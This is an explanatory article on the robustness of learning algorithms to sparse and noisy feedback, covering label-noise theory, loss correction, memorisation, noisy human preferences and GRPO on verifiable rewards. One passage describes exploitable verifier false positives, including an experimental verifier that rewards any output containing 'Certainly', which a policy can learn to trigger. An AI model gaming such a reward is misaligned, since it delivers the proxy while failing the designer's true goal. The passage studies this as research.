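# Robustness of learning algorithms to sparse and noisy feedback

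## What are sparse and noisy feedback, and what counts as robustness to them?

Machine-learning systems improve by adjusting to feedback, such as a label on an example, a score in a game, a person's preference between two answers or a written critique. Feedback is sparse when it comes rarely, typically once at the end of a long attempt, and noisy when it is sometimes wrong. Feedback that is sparse, noisy or both can be called "loose feedback". A learning algorithm is robust to loose feedback if it does well despite these defects.

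Feedback is rarely clean in practice. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors among the causes of wrong labels. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer, depending on the configuration.

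### Labels and rewards

In supervised learning, the algorithm receives examples, each pairing an instance with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat". It searches for a rule whose predictions match as many of the labels as possible. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and receives a reward, a number that grades what it did, but it isn't given the right output. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions or words, now usually a neural network. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task under that policy.

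Arithmetic is a good running example. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A good solution takes two steps, subtracting to get −661.119 and then adding to get 79.637. The model writes the solution one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a few digits or a symbol.

A trainer can grade such a solution at three levels of detail:

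- Per token. In supervised training on a worked solution, each token of the solution serves as a label for the model's prediction at that position. On-policy distillation achieves the same density on the model's own attempts: a stronger teacher model supplies, at every position, its probabilities for all possible next tokens.
- Per step. A grader scores the subtraction and the addition separately.
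- On the final answer only. A program compares the result with 79.637 and pays 1 or 0.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines whether an attempt passes or fails. The program or model that decides whether to reward an attempt is called the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) defines the reward as zero at every step before the last, and the reward at the last step evaluates the final answer.

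### Density and accuracy

Feedback at every step or token is dense, whether or not it is accurate. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (Shi, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) contrasts training on a verifier's verdict, which is sparse but based on whether the answer is correct, with training on a teacher's probabilities, which are dense but reflect only the teacher's preferences and can conflict with the verdict. In the arithmetic example, a hand-checked worked solution is dense and accurate, while feedback from a teacher model that slips on decimals is dense and noisy. A correct answer key is sparse and accurate, but misprints would make it noisy.

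Engineers can sometimes make a sparse signal denser. *T1* (2026) trains agents on long computer tasks, many of which were too hard for the model to complete. Every failed attempt scored zero, even if it met some of the requirements, so *T1* switched to rewarding the number of individual checks an attempt passed. Written feedback can also make the signal denser. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) shows the model error messages or a judge's comments on its failed attempt, then uses the model's revised token predictions as a dense target. The critique still arrives once per attempt, but it contains far more information than a single number.

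The word "sparse" also covers two difficulties that need not occur together. The first is delay, when the reward comes long after the action that earned it. If the final sum is wrong, the learner cannot tell from the grade whether the subtraction or the addition failed, which is the problem of credit assignment. The second is rarity, when almost nothing the learner tries earns a reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that the literature often confounds the two, although delayed rewards can be frequent. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, call delay temporal sparsity and rarity spatial sparsity, and note that either can be present without the other. A model that solves half its sums under final-answer grading earns rewards often, but only after several steps. Guessing a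 ten-digit number in one go is rarely rewarded, though a correct guess is rewarded immediately. Grading each attempt once therefore delays the reward whenever the attempt takes several steps, and whether the reward is also rare depends on how good the policy already is.

### Kinds of error

Noise in the feedback differs from noise in the inputs. If the answer key for the running example gives 79.673, the feedback is wrong but the problem is unchanged. A scanning fault that turns 993.538 into 933.538 before it reaches the model changes the problem itself. Diochnos makes the same distinction between noise that alters labels and "malicious" noise, in which an adversary can also alter the instance and so can do more damage.

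Researchers in supervised learning classify label errors by what the probability of an error depends on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines three models. Symmetric noise flips every label with the same fixed probability. Under class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true class, as when annotators mistake wolves for dogs more often than dogs for wolves. Under instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the example, as when a blurred scan is mislabeled more often than a sharp one.

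Research on reinforcement learning uses a coarser division. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends at most on whether the attempt was right or wrong. Random errors include both symmetric and class-conditional noise. An error is systematic if it depends on some other property of the task or the attempt, such as its format. For example, a checker that compares strings makes a systematic error when it rejects "1/2" because the answer key lists "0.5".

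An exploitable false positive is a systematic error that rewards wrong attempts and that the policy can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built a verifier with this flaw, which rewards any output containing the word "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must be able to produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it; otherwise the error is systematic but not exploitable. This kind of error has no counterpart in a supervised dataset, where the labels stay fixed whatever the learner does. A reinforcement learner generates its own attempts, so the verifier's error rates can shift as the policy changes.

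Exploitable errors make it necessary to distinguish the true reward from the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designer wants, in this case correct sums, and the proxy reward is what the training signal measures. Measuring both requires a trustworthy check of every attempt, which is one reason researchers like arithmetic. Even with such a check, the designer must decide whether the aim is correct answers or valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps, such as two slips that cancel, counts as a false positive.

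### Error rates and Youden's J

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier rewards, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct attempts that it does not reward. Gupta and Joshi report an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2% for a language model acting as verifier on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. For 1,000 attempts, half of them correct, these rates give the following counts.

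| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempts | 419 | 81 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Wrong attempts | 168 (false positives) | 332 | 500 |

Youden's J condenses the two rates into one number:

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

For this verifier, J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502, which is the gap between the average reward for right attempts (0.838) and for wrong ones (0.336). A rule-based checker on the same problems, with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, has a J of 0.896. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that rewards wrong attempts more often than right ones (Rad, Filom and colleagues, *Rate or Fate?*, 2026). When errors are random, the sign of J determines the direction of learning.

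Supervised learning has the same threshold. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 (J > 0) for every instance. Requiring this for every instance matters because a verifier with J well above 0 overall can still have a negative J on one type of problem.

Accuracy, unlike J, depends on the share of attempts that are right. The verifier in the table gives the correct verdict on 75% of attempts. If only one attempt in five were right, roughly the rate at which the models of Egashira and colleagues started, accuracy would fall to 70% and only 38% of the rewarded attempts would be right, but J would still be 0.502. Swapping the two error rates would then raise accuracy to 80%, again without changing J. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns, about its own experiments, that swapping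 the rates keeps accuracy the same only if half the attempts are right.

### GRPO on a group of four

Most of the recent evidence on loose rewards comes from one algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO uses an advantage, a measure of how much better an attempt did than the average attempt it is compared with. Older methods train a second network to estimate that average. GRPO calculates it from other attempts at the same problem, in four steps.

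1. Sample. The policy writes several solutions to one problem. Egashira and colleagues used four per problem, *DeepSeekMath* 64.
2. Score. The verifier checks each solution. Suppose that only the first of four is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. Normalise. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantage of attempt *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

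where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The right attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

4. Update. The algorithm changes the network's parameters θ so that solutions with positive advantages become more probable and the others less so. With learning rate η, group size G, problem x and solutions y, the core of the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

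This core usually comes with two mechanisms that discourage large changes to the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, often a copy of the model from before the training.

Every token in a solution receives the same advantage. If a rollout gets the subtraction right and the addition wrong, the update makes both less probable. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a per-step version, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If the addition is the last step, the advantage of its tokens is then just the normalised score for the addition.

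Because the advantages are relative, a single wrong verdict changes the lesson from the whole group:

| Attempt | Advantage, correct verdicts | Advantage, false positive on B | Advantage, false negative on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | +1.73 | +1.00 | 0 |
| B (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.00 | 0 |
| C (wrong) | −0.58 | −1.00 | 0 |
| D (wrong) | −0.58 | −1.00 | 0 |

The false positive gives B as much credit as A gets. The false negative leaves four equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Groups with equal rewards are common even under a perfect verifier, since a policy that rarely succeeds will often fail all four attempts. In such a group, a lone false positive would receive the full advantage of +1.73.

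Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare outcomes. A single success in a group of 64 would get an advantage of 7.9, whether or not the success was genuine. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias towards questions with little variation in their results, and some variants of GRPO omit the division. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the definition of the standard deviation also varies. Dividing the summed squares by three instead of four changes the advantages in the example to +1.5 and −0.5.

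### Three meanings of robustness

A claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies what should stay stable and against what. In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness as the stability of a target when a modifier changes, over a certain domain of changes and within a certain tolerance. Work on sparse and noisy feedback uses "robustness" for three different pairs of target and modifier.

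The most common target is final performance, with the training feedback as the modifier. An algorithm is robust in this sense if it ends at about the same true reward with bad feedback as with good. Speed is a separate target, measured by the number of updates or the amount of feedback the algorithm needs to get there. Egashira and colleagues classify training runs in a way that separates final performance from speed. A delayed run lags behind the clean one but ends at a similar level, so it is robust in final performance but not in speed. A run that plateaus settles at a lower level, and a run that collapses loses ability it had gained, so neither is robust in final performance.

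Common ways of measuring results can blur this distinction. Comparing runs after a fixed number of updates may make a slow run look like a worse one. Peak reward, which *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* uses in one set of tests, can make a run look better than it is, because the peak stays high even if performance later collapses.

The remaining meaning of robustness concerns how well the finished policy performs (the target) as the conditions of use change (the modifier). A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. Freiesleben and Grote cite a system that matched certified specialists at grading eye photographs for diabetic damage, but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand because of poor lighting. Such a failure can happen even when the labels are correct. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming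 and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) adds two other uses of the word, for resistance to deliberately perturbed inputs and for statistical methods that tolerate outliers.

A finished policy and a learning algorithm can each be robust, but the tests differ. To test a policy, an experimenter freezes it, varies the conditions and measures the results. To test an algorithm, the experimenter trains repeatedly with better and worse feedback and compares the resulting policies. If GRPO reaches the same score on sums of three to six terms with a tenth of its rewards flipped as with none, that is evidence that the algorithm is robust to that noise. It doesn't show whether the resulting policy can add ten terms. A policy trained on an answer key without errors might be able to, even if the same algorithm would have failed with an answer key that had some.

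## How many wrong labels can a supervised learner absorb?

If label errors are random, a learner with two classes can tolerate any error rate below 50%, given enough data. Angluin and Laird (1988) proved this in *Learning From Noisy Examples* for learners that choose from a finite list of rules. The case of deep networks is less straightforward because they can memorise individual wrong labels. When the errors depend on the input, even unlimited data may not be enough.

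### Random flips

Angluin and Laird use the example of a customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers by sight. During training the official searches every traveller, and each result serves as a label. If the searches are never wrong, the official can reject any rule that disagrees with even one result. But a single mistaken search can eliminate the correct rule, so Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

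Suppose that each label is wrong with probability *e*, whatever the example. A classifier with true error *d* disagrees with a label in two cases: the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or the classifier is right and the label is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$\text{observed error} = d(1-e) + (1-d)e = e + (1-2e)\,d$$

When *e* is below one half, 1 − 2*e* is positive, so the classifier with the lowest true error also has the lowest observed error. At one half, every classifier has an observed error of 50%, and above one half, the ranking reverses. The factor 1 − 2*e* is Youden's J for a labeller whose false-positive and false-negative rates both equal *e*.

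Random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers but shrink the gaps between their error rates. At *e* = 0.4, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 15% have observed errors of 41% and 43%, so a ten-point gap becomes a two-point gap. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one fifth as large takes about 25 times as much data when both classifiers share the same test examples. With a separate sample for each, it takes about 70 times as much, because an error rate near 42% also varies more from sample to sample than one near 10%.

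The same square appears in the guarantee. Suppose the official has *N* candidate rules, accepts a true error of at most ε and accepts a probability δ of ending up with a worse rule. With clean labels, (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ) examples are enough. With flips at a known rate *e*, Angluin and Laird's argument gives

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2e)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

For 1,000 rules, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, a sufficient number of examples is 55 with clean labels, about 1,600 with 20% of labels flipped and about 14,400 with 40% flipped. A learner may manage with fewer. These figures don't account for computing time. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even when there is enough data.

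The guarantee depends heavily on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li for an adversary who controls a share of the examples. If that share is at least as large as the error rate the learner is willing to accept, then for a wide range of problems no algorithm can guarantee success. A learner that accepts 20% error can therefore learn even when 40% of the labels are flipped at random, but has no such guarantee when an adversary controls 20% of the examples.

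With more than two classes, a learner can still learn when most of the labels are wrong. If the errors spread evenly over the other *K* − 1 classes, the factor 1 − 2*e* becomes 1 − *eK*/(*K* − 1). For ten classes, this stays positive until 90% of the labels are wrong, because below that rate the correct class is still the most common label for each kind of example.

### Correcting the loss

Counting disagreements works less well when the flip rates differ between classes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out how far unequal rates shift the best decision rule. Suppose that searches miss 40% of smugglers and wrongly accuse 10% of innocent travellers. The rule that best fits these labels flags a traveller only if the true probability of smuggling exceeds 80%, instead of the 50% threshold that would be best with correct labels.

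Knowing the flip rates makes it possible to remove this bias. Learning algorithms usually minimise a loss ℓ, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Write ρ₊ for the probability that a positive label flips and ρ₋ for the probability that a negative one does. Natarajan and colleagues replace the loss with

$$\tilde\ell(+) = \frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell(+) - \rho_+\,\ell(-)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}, \qquad \tilde\ell(-) = \frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell(-) - \rho_-\,\ell(+)}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}$$

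where the sign in brackets is the observed label. Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. The denominator is Youden's J, and as it approaches zero the corrected loss becomes more and more sensitive to each label.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this method to many classes and called it the backward correction. They multiply the losses by the inverse of a matrix *T*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a label of class *i* turns into class *j*. Their alternative, the forward correction, applies the flip rates to the prediction instead of removing their effect from the loss. If a network gives the positive class a probability of 0.9 and 40% of labels flip, a positive label should appear with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The forward correction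 compares 0.58 with the observed label.

The table shows the losses for that prediction when the true class is positive. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label.

| Loss | Label intact | Label flipped | Average with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| Backward | −4.29 | 6.70 | 0.11 |
| Forward | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

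The backward correction gives the clean loss of 0.11 on average, but the individual values are large positive and negative numbers. The forward-corrected loss varies much less. Its average differs from the clean loss, but Patrini and colleagues proved that the same predictions minimise both losses, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

Both corrections need the flip rates, which can't be determined from noisy labels alone. If 58% of the labels on some type of image are "cat", the labels may be perfect and the images ambiguous, or 90% of the images may show cats and 40% of the labels may be flipped. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates by cross-validation. Patrini and colleagues assumed that every class has some unmistakable examples, so that any disagreement among their labels must be noise. They trained a network on the noisy labels, found the examples it was most confident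 about, and estimated the flip rates from its predictions on them.

They tested the corrections on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). In the hardest tests, 60% of the labels in the affected classes were changed to one specific wrong class, so wrong labels outnumbered right ones in those classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images.

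| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (14-layer network) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 53.0 | 57.6 | 17.1 |
| Backward, true rates | 93.0 | 75.2 | 36.8 |
| Forward, true rates | 97.3 | 84.5 | 68.4 |
| Backward, estimated rates | 67.4 | 66.7 | 18.5 |
| Forward, estimated rates | 64.9 | 74.8 | 15.9 |

The forward correction nearly eliminated the damage when it used the true rates. Estimated rates helped much less, and hardly at all on CIFAR-100. The uncorrected network already scored 97.5% on MNIST at 20% flips, so there was little to correct. The backward correction has the stronger guarantee but did worse than the forward correction when both used the true rates, possibly because large swings in its loss make optimisation harder.

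A network can still overfit with a forward-corrected loss. *Label Noise* (2023) addresses this by putting a lower bound on the training loss. When 40% of labels are randomly flipped between two classes, no classifier can achieve an average cross-entropy below 0.673 on fresh noisy labels, so a training loss well below that level is a sign of memorisation. Researchers have since applied loss correction to GRPO, with the verifier's verdict in place of the label.

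### Memorisation in deep networks

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image networks can fit completely random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. Networks trained this way had an error of about 90% on new CIFAR-10 images, the same as guessing. A network can therefore score perfectly on noisy training data without learning anything useful.

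The order in which networks fit their labels offers some protection against wrong ones. *ChronoSelect* (2025) credits Arpit and colleagues with showing that networks first learn simple patterns from correctly labelled examples and only later fit the labels that contradict them. That order is the reason for stopping training early and for the small-loss rule, which many methods use to treat examples with a persistently low loss as probably correctly labelled.

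Rolnick, Veit and colleagues showed how much uniform noise ordinary training can tolerate in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They kept all the correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, with 100 random labels for every clean one, a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, although only about 11 labels in 101 were right. On CIFAR-10, with 10 random labels per clean one, accuracy was above 85%. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, with 5 random labels per clean one, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

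With 100 random MNIST labels per clean one, the factor in the ten-class formula is 1/101, so a ten-point gap in true error becomes an observed gap of only 0.1 points. Rolnick and colleagues' figures for the data required also fit the square law. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones and 10,000 when each came with 50, or 22,000 and 510,000 labels in total. That is a 23-fold increase, close to the 21.5-fold increase the square law predicts when the factor falls from 1/11 to 1/51.

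Adding bad labels is much less harmful than replacing good ones. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) corrupted 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 without adding any images, and a network trained from scratch reached only 27% accuracy. Rolnick and colleagues' mixture of ten random labels per clean one had about the same share of wrong labels, 82%, but it kept all 50,000 clean ones, while Szczecina and colleagues' dataset had only 10,000 left. The networks and training lengths also differed, so the number of clean labels doesn't explain the whole difference in accuracy. However, Rolnick and colleagues did find that losing correct examples hurt more than adding wrong ones.

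Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured memorisation more directly. They trained small networks on MNIST with various shares of wrong labels, then measured how much a network's predictions reveal about the noisy label to someone who already knows the true digit. On the training images this measure rose as the networks memorised more of the wrong labels, but on new images with freshly drawn wrong labels it stayed near zero, so the memorisation was specific to the training images. Baygorrea and Gomes also made every label wrong, choosing each at random from the nine incorrect digits. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would achieve. The ten-class formula predicts this result, because at *e* = 1 the factor is −1/9, so the classifier that best fits the labels is always wrong.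 The predictions still contained information about the true digit.

Language models can also learn the rule first and memorise the errors later. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answers to almost all the mislabelled sums, despite having seen only wrong answers to them. Later they memorised the wrong answers while still solving new sums almost perfectly.

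Memorising the errors therefore need not destroy the rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found stronger evidence of this by training two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder after division by 113. They made up to 80% of the training answers wrong and trained the networks until they fitted those answers. At 80% noise, the networks' raw answers to new problems were poor. But each neuron's weights contained a periodic pattern, and when Liu and Lu kept only its strongest frequency, the network solved new problems almost perfectly. They used their knowledge of the solution's mathematical form to choose this filter. Splitting the neurons into one group for the rule and another for memorisation, which didn't rely on such knowledge, improved accuracy much less.

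Liu and Lu also found that their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training, the reverse of the usual order. A three-layer network on MNIST did the same. Liu and Lu used the full dataset for each update instead of a small batch, and suggest that a wrong label can then produce a larger gradient than a correct one. Early stopping and the small-loss rule may therefore be less reliable for this kind of training.

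### Errors that depend on the input

When label noise is random, the correct class is still the most common label for every kind of example. Errors that depend on the input can make a wrong class the most common label for some kinds of example, even if the overall error rate is low. Suppose that searches are wrong 5% of the time for nine travellers in ten, but 60% of the time for the tenth, who carries an unusual type of suitcase. The correct rule disagrees with the 10.5% of labels that are wrong, but a rule that is wrong about every traveller with the unusual suitcase and right about everyone else disagrees with only 8.5% of labels. More searches would make the official more confident in the wrong rule. If the same 10.5% of errors had been random, the correct rule would have disagreed with the fewest labels.

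Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, compared input-dependent and random label noise in image classification. They trained "rater" models of varying quality on about half of each dataset and used them to label the rest, so errors fell mainly on images that were hard to classify. They then trained classifiers on these labels and on randomly flipped labels with the same error rate. In two-class tasks, most algorithms did worse with the raters' labels, whose errors cluster around the boundary the classifier has to find. On CIFAR-100, most did better with the raters' labels, because the raters tended to confuse similar classes, such as two mammals, and so left the broader distinctions intact. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. Whether input-dependent noise is harder to learn from than random noise at the same error rate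 therefore depends on which distinctions between classes the errors obscure.

The raters' errors reduced performance more on easy tasks. As noise increased, accuracy fell faster for telling cats from dogs (97.8% with clean labels) than for detecting cancer in tissue scans (87.7% with clean labels). Noise also reduced performance more when one class was much rarer than the other.

Remedies designed for random flips usually helped less with the raters' labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Gu and colleagues also tried the forward correction, but it didn't improve significantly on ordinary training. It uses one matrix of flip rates per dataset, which cannot describe errors that vary from image to image. The raters' labels are also simulated, though they were closer to human labels than random flips were. At the lowest noise level, their average distance from the human label distribution was 0.180,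 compared with 0.207 for uniform flips, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Pretraining

A network that already has good features depends less on its labels. Szczecina and colleagues tested this with self-supervised learning, which trains on images without labels. Their main method, SimCLR, makes altered copies of each image by cropping and recolouring it. It then trains the network to give copies of the same image similar representations and copies of different images dissimilar ones. The researchers pretrained the network this way for 100 passes over the target dataset, then trained it for 10 passes on the noisy labels. They compared it with a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

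| Wrong labels | From scratch | ImageNet pretraining | Self-supervised, same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

Self-supervised pretraining added about 5 points even with clean labels, so not all of the benefit is resistance to noise. But the gain grew to 30 points at 80% noise, where ImageNet pretraining added only 6. The advantage also lasted when the researchers extended the labelled phase to 100 passes. Pretrained networks still overfitted, but less quickly than networks trained from scratch.

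Pretraining helped less when the wrong labels came from human annotators. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the images, it raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.7%, a gain of 6 points, compared with nearly 10 for random errors at the same rate. The pretraining data also has to suit the task. Gu and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining made networks more resistant to noisy labels on everyday photographs but not on tissue scans. On a segmentation dataset with only about 1,500 training images, Szczecina and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining worked better than self-supervision on the target images alone, and that combining the two worked better still.

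In language-model pretraining, the label at each position is the next token. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens, which imitated the gibberish that decoding errors leave in web data. When random tokens made up 5% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%, and at 20% it rose by about 1%. Part of this increase occurred because the noisy models had seen less clean text after the same number of updates.

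Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks also barely changed. With a simple linear classifier on top of each model, it was 71.2% for the model trained on clean text, 71.1% with 5% uniform noise and 71.3% with 20%. However, loss on clean text doesn't fully measure the damage. Concentrating 5% noise on a narrow range of tokens lowered the average to 69.8%, even though it raised the loss on clean text less than the uniform noise did.

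Random text is a mild form of noise because the inputs are meaningless as well as the targets. The model learns to predict poorly after gibberish, but this rarely affects its predictions after ordinary sentences. Rolnick and colleagues saw the same thing with images. Adding randomly labelled white-noise images to CIFAR-10 didn't lower accuracy, but adding randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images did. A fluent but false sentence would be a closer counterpart to a flipped label, and Ru and colleagues didn't test that.

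### Human preferences as labels

Developers often use human judgements to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The judgements are labels, so errors in them affect the reward model much as label errors affect any other classifier.

In the common case, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *s*, and the standard Bradley–Terry model takes the probability that A beats B to be σ(*s*_A − *s*_B), where σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If a fraction *e* of the choices flip at random, the observed probability is

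$$P(\text{A chosen}) = e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

which has the same form as the formula for classification error. With 20% flips, a true preference of 90% appears as 74%, and a true preference of 99% as 79.4%. The score gaps that reproduce these probabilities are 1.05 and 1.35, where the true gaps are 2.20 and 4.60. The better answer still gets the higher score, but a moderate preference and an overwhelming one become hard to tell apart. No matter how much better one answer is, the gap fitted to their comparison can't exceed 1.39.

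The compression also makes the scores inconsistent. If A's true score is 2.20 above B's, and B's is 2.20 above C's, the gap estimated from noisy comparisons is 1.05 for each pair. These add up to 2.10 between A and C, but the estimate from comparing A with C directly is 1.34. No single set of scores can match all three estimates, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the annotators compared. The size of the gaps matters later, when policy training balances the reward against a KL penalty.

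Human errors are unlikely to be this uniform. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks to move a meeting to 10 AM. Annotators will readily agree that an answer naming 2 PM is worse. They will disagree more often over whether practical advice or sympathy is the better reply to someone in distress. If annotators choose the worse answer more than half the time in some type of comparison, the reward model will learn the wrong order for that type.

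*CleanRM* uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate a separate pair of flip rates for every item. It applies to ratings of single answers as good or bad, not to comparisons, but the same equation links observed and true probabilities. A small network predicts the two flip rates for each rated answer, and the method uses them to convert the noisy rating into an estimate of the true one. Training adjusts the network so that the estimated ratings and the content of the answers jointly match the clean set as closely as possible. The reward model then trains with the backward correction, using these estimated rates.

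Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of three rating datasets as clean data and corrupted the rest at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table gives R², which is 1 when predictions are perfect and negative when they are worse than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| *CleanRM* with one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
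| *CleanRM* with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Best rival without clean ratings | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best rival with clean ratings | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| *CleanRM* | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing the individual flip rates with a single one removed between 46% and 75% of the gain over uncorrected training, depending on the dataset. Several methods that used clean ratings did worse than the best method without them. The backward correction did better than the forward one here, the reverse of what Patrini and colleagues usually found, so neither is better in every setting.

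The policy also improved. Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with GRPO. Its score on the safety test HarmBench was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with the best competing method and 0.794 with *CleanRM*.

The simulated errors may make the method look better than it is. Their rates came from another reward model's predictions, and a network can probably learn that pattern more easily than the mistakes of real annotators. The main comparison also omits a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it doesn't show how much the noisy ratings add.

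Patrini and colleagues made that comparison using a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web and 50,000 with clean labels. Training on the clean labels alone gave 75.2% accuracy. Training on the noisy labels with the forward correction gave 69.8%, only 0.9 points more than without the correction. Training on the noisy labels first and then on the clean ones gave 80.4%.

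## What does sparse feedback cost a learner?

Sparse feedback slows learning even when every verdict is correct. A learner that gets one verdict per attempt may need many attempts before one succeeds (the exploration problem), and the verdict doesn't show which steps were right or wrong (the credit assignment problem). A pass-or-fail verdict also carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was.

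### Exploration

Suppose a task consists of 20 binary choices and gives a reward only if all 20 are right. Random guessing succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. If a grader marked each choice separately, one attempt would be enough to learn all the right answers, because whenever a choice is marked wrong, the other option must be right.

A pretrained language model does much better than random guessing on many tasks, but its success rate still determines how much of a GRPO batch is useful. Only groups with both successes and failures contribute to the update. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, their share among groups of size *G* is

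$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

At a success rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. The rest give no gradient from the reward. The trainer has to sample about 1,300 groups, or 10,400 attempts, to get 100 useful groups.

| Success rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 100% |
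| 90% | 57.0% | 99.9% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they require proportionally more attempts and don't raise the fraction that succeed. The problem also occurs when nearly every attempt succeeds.

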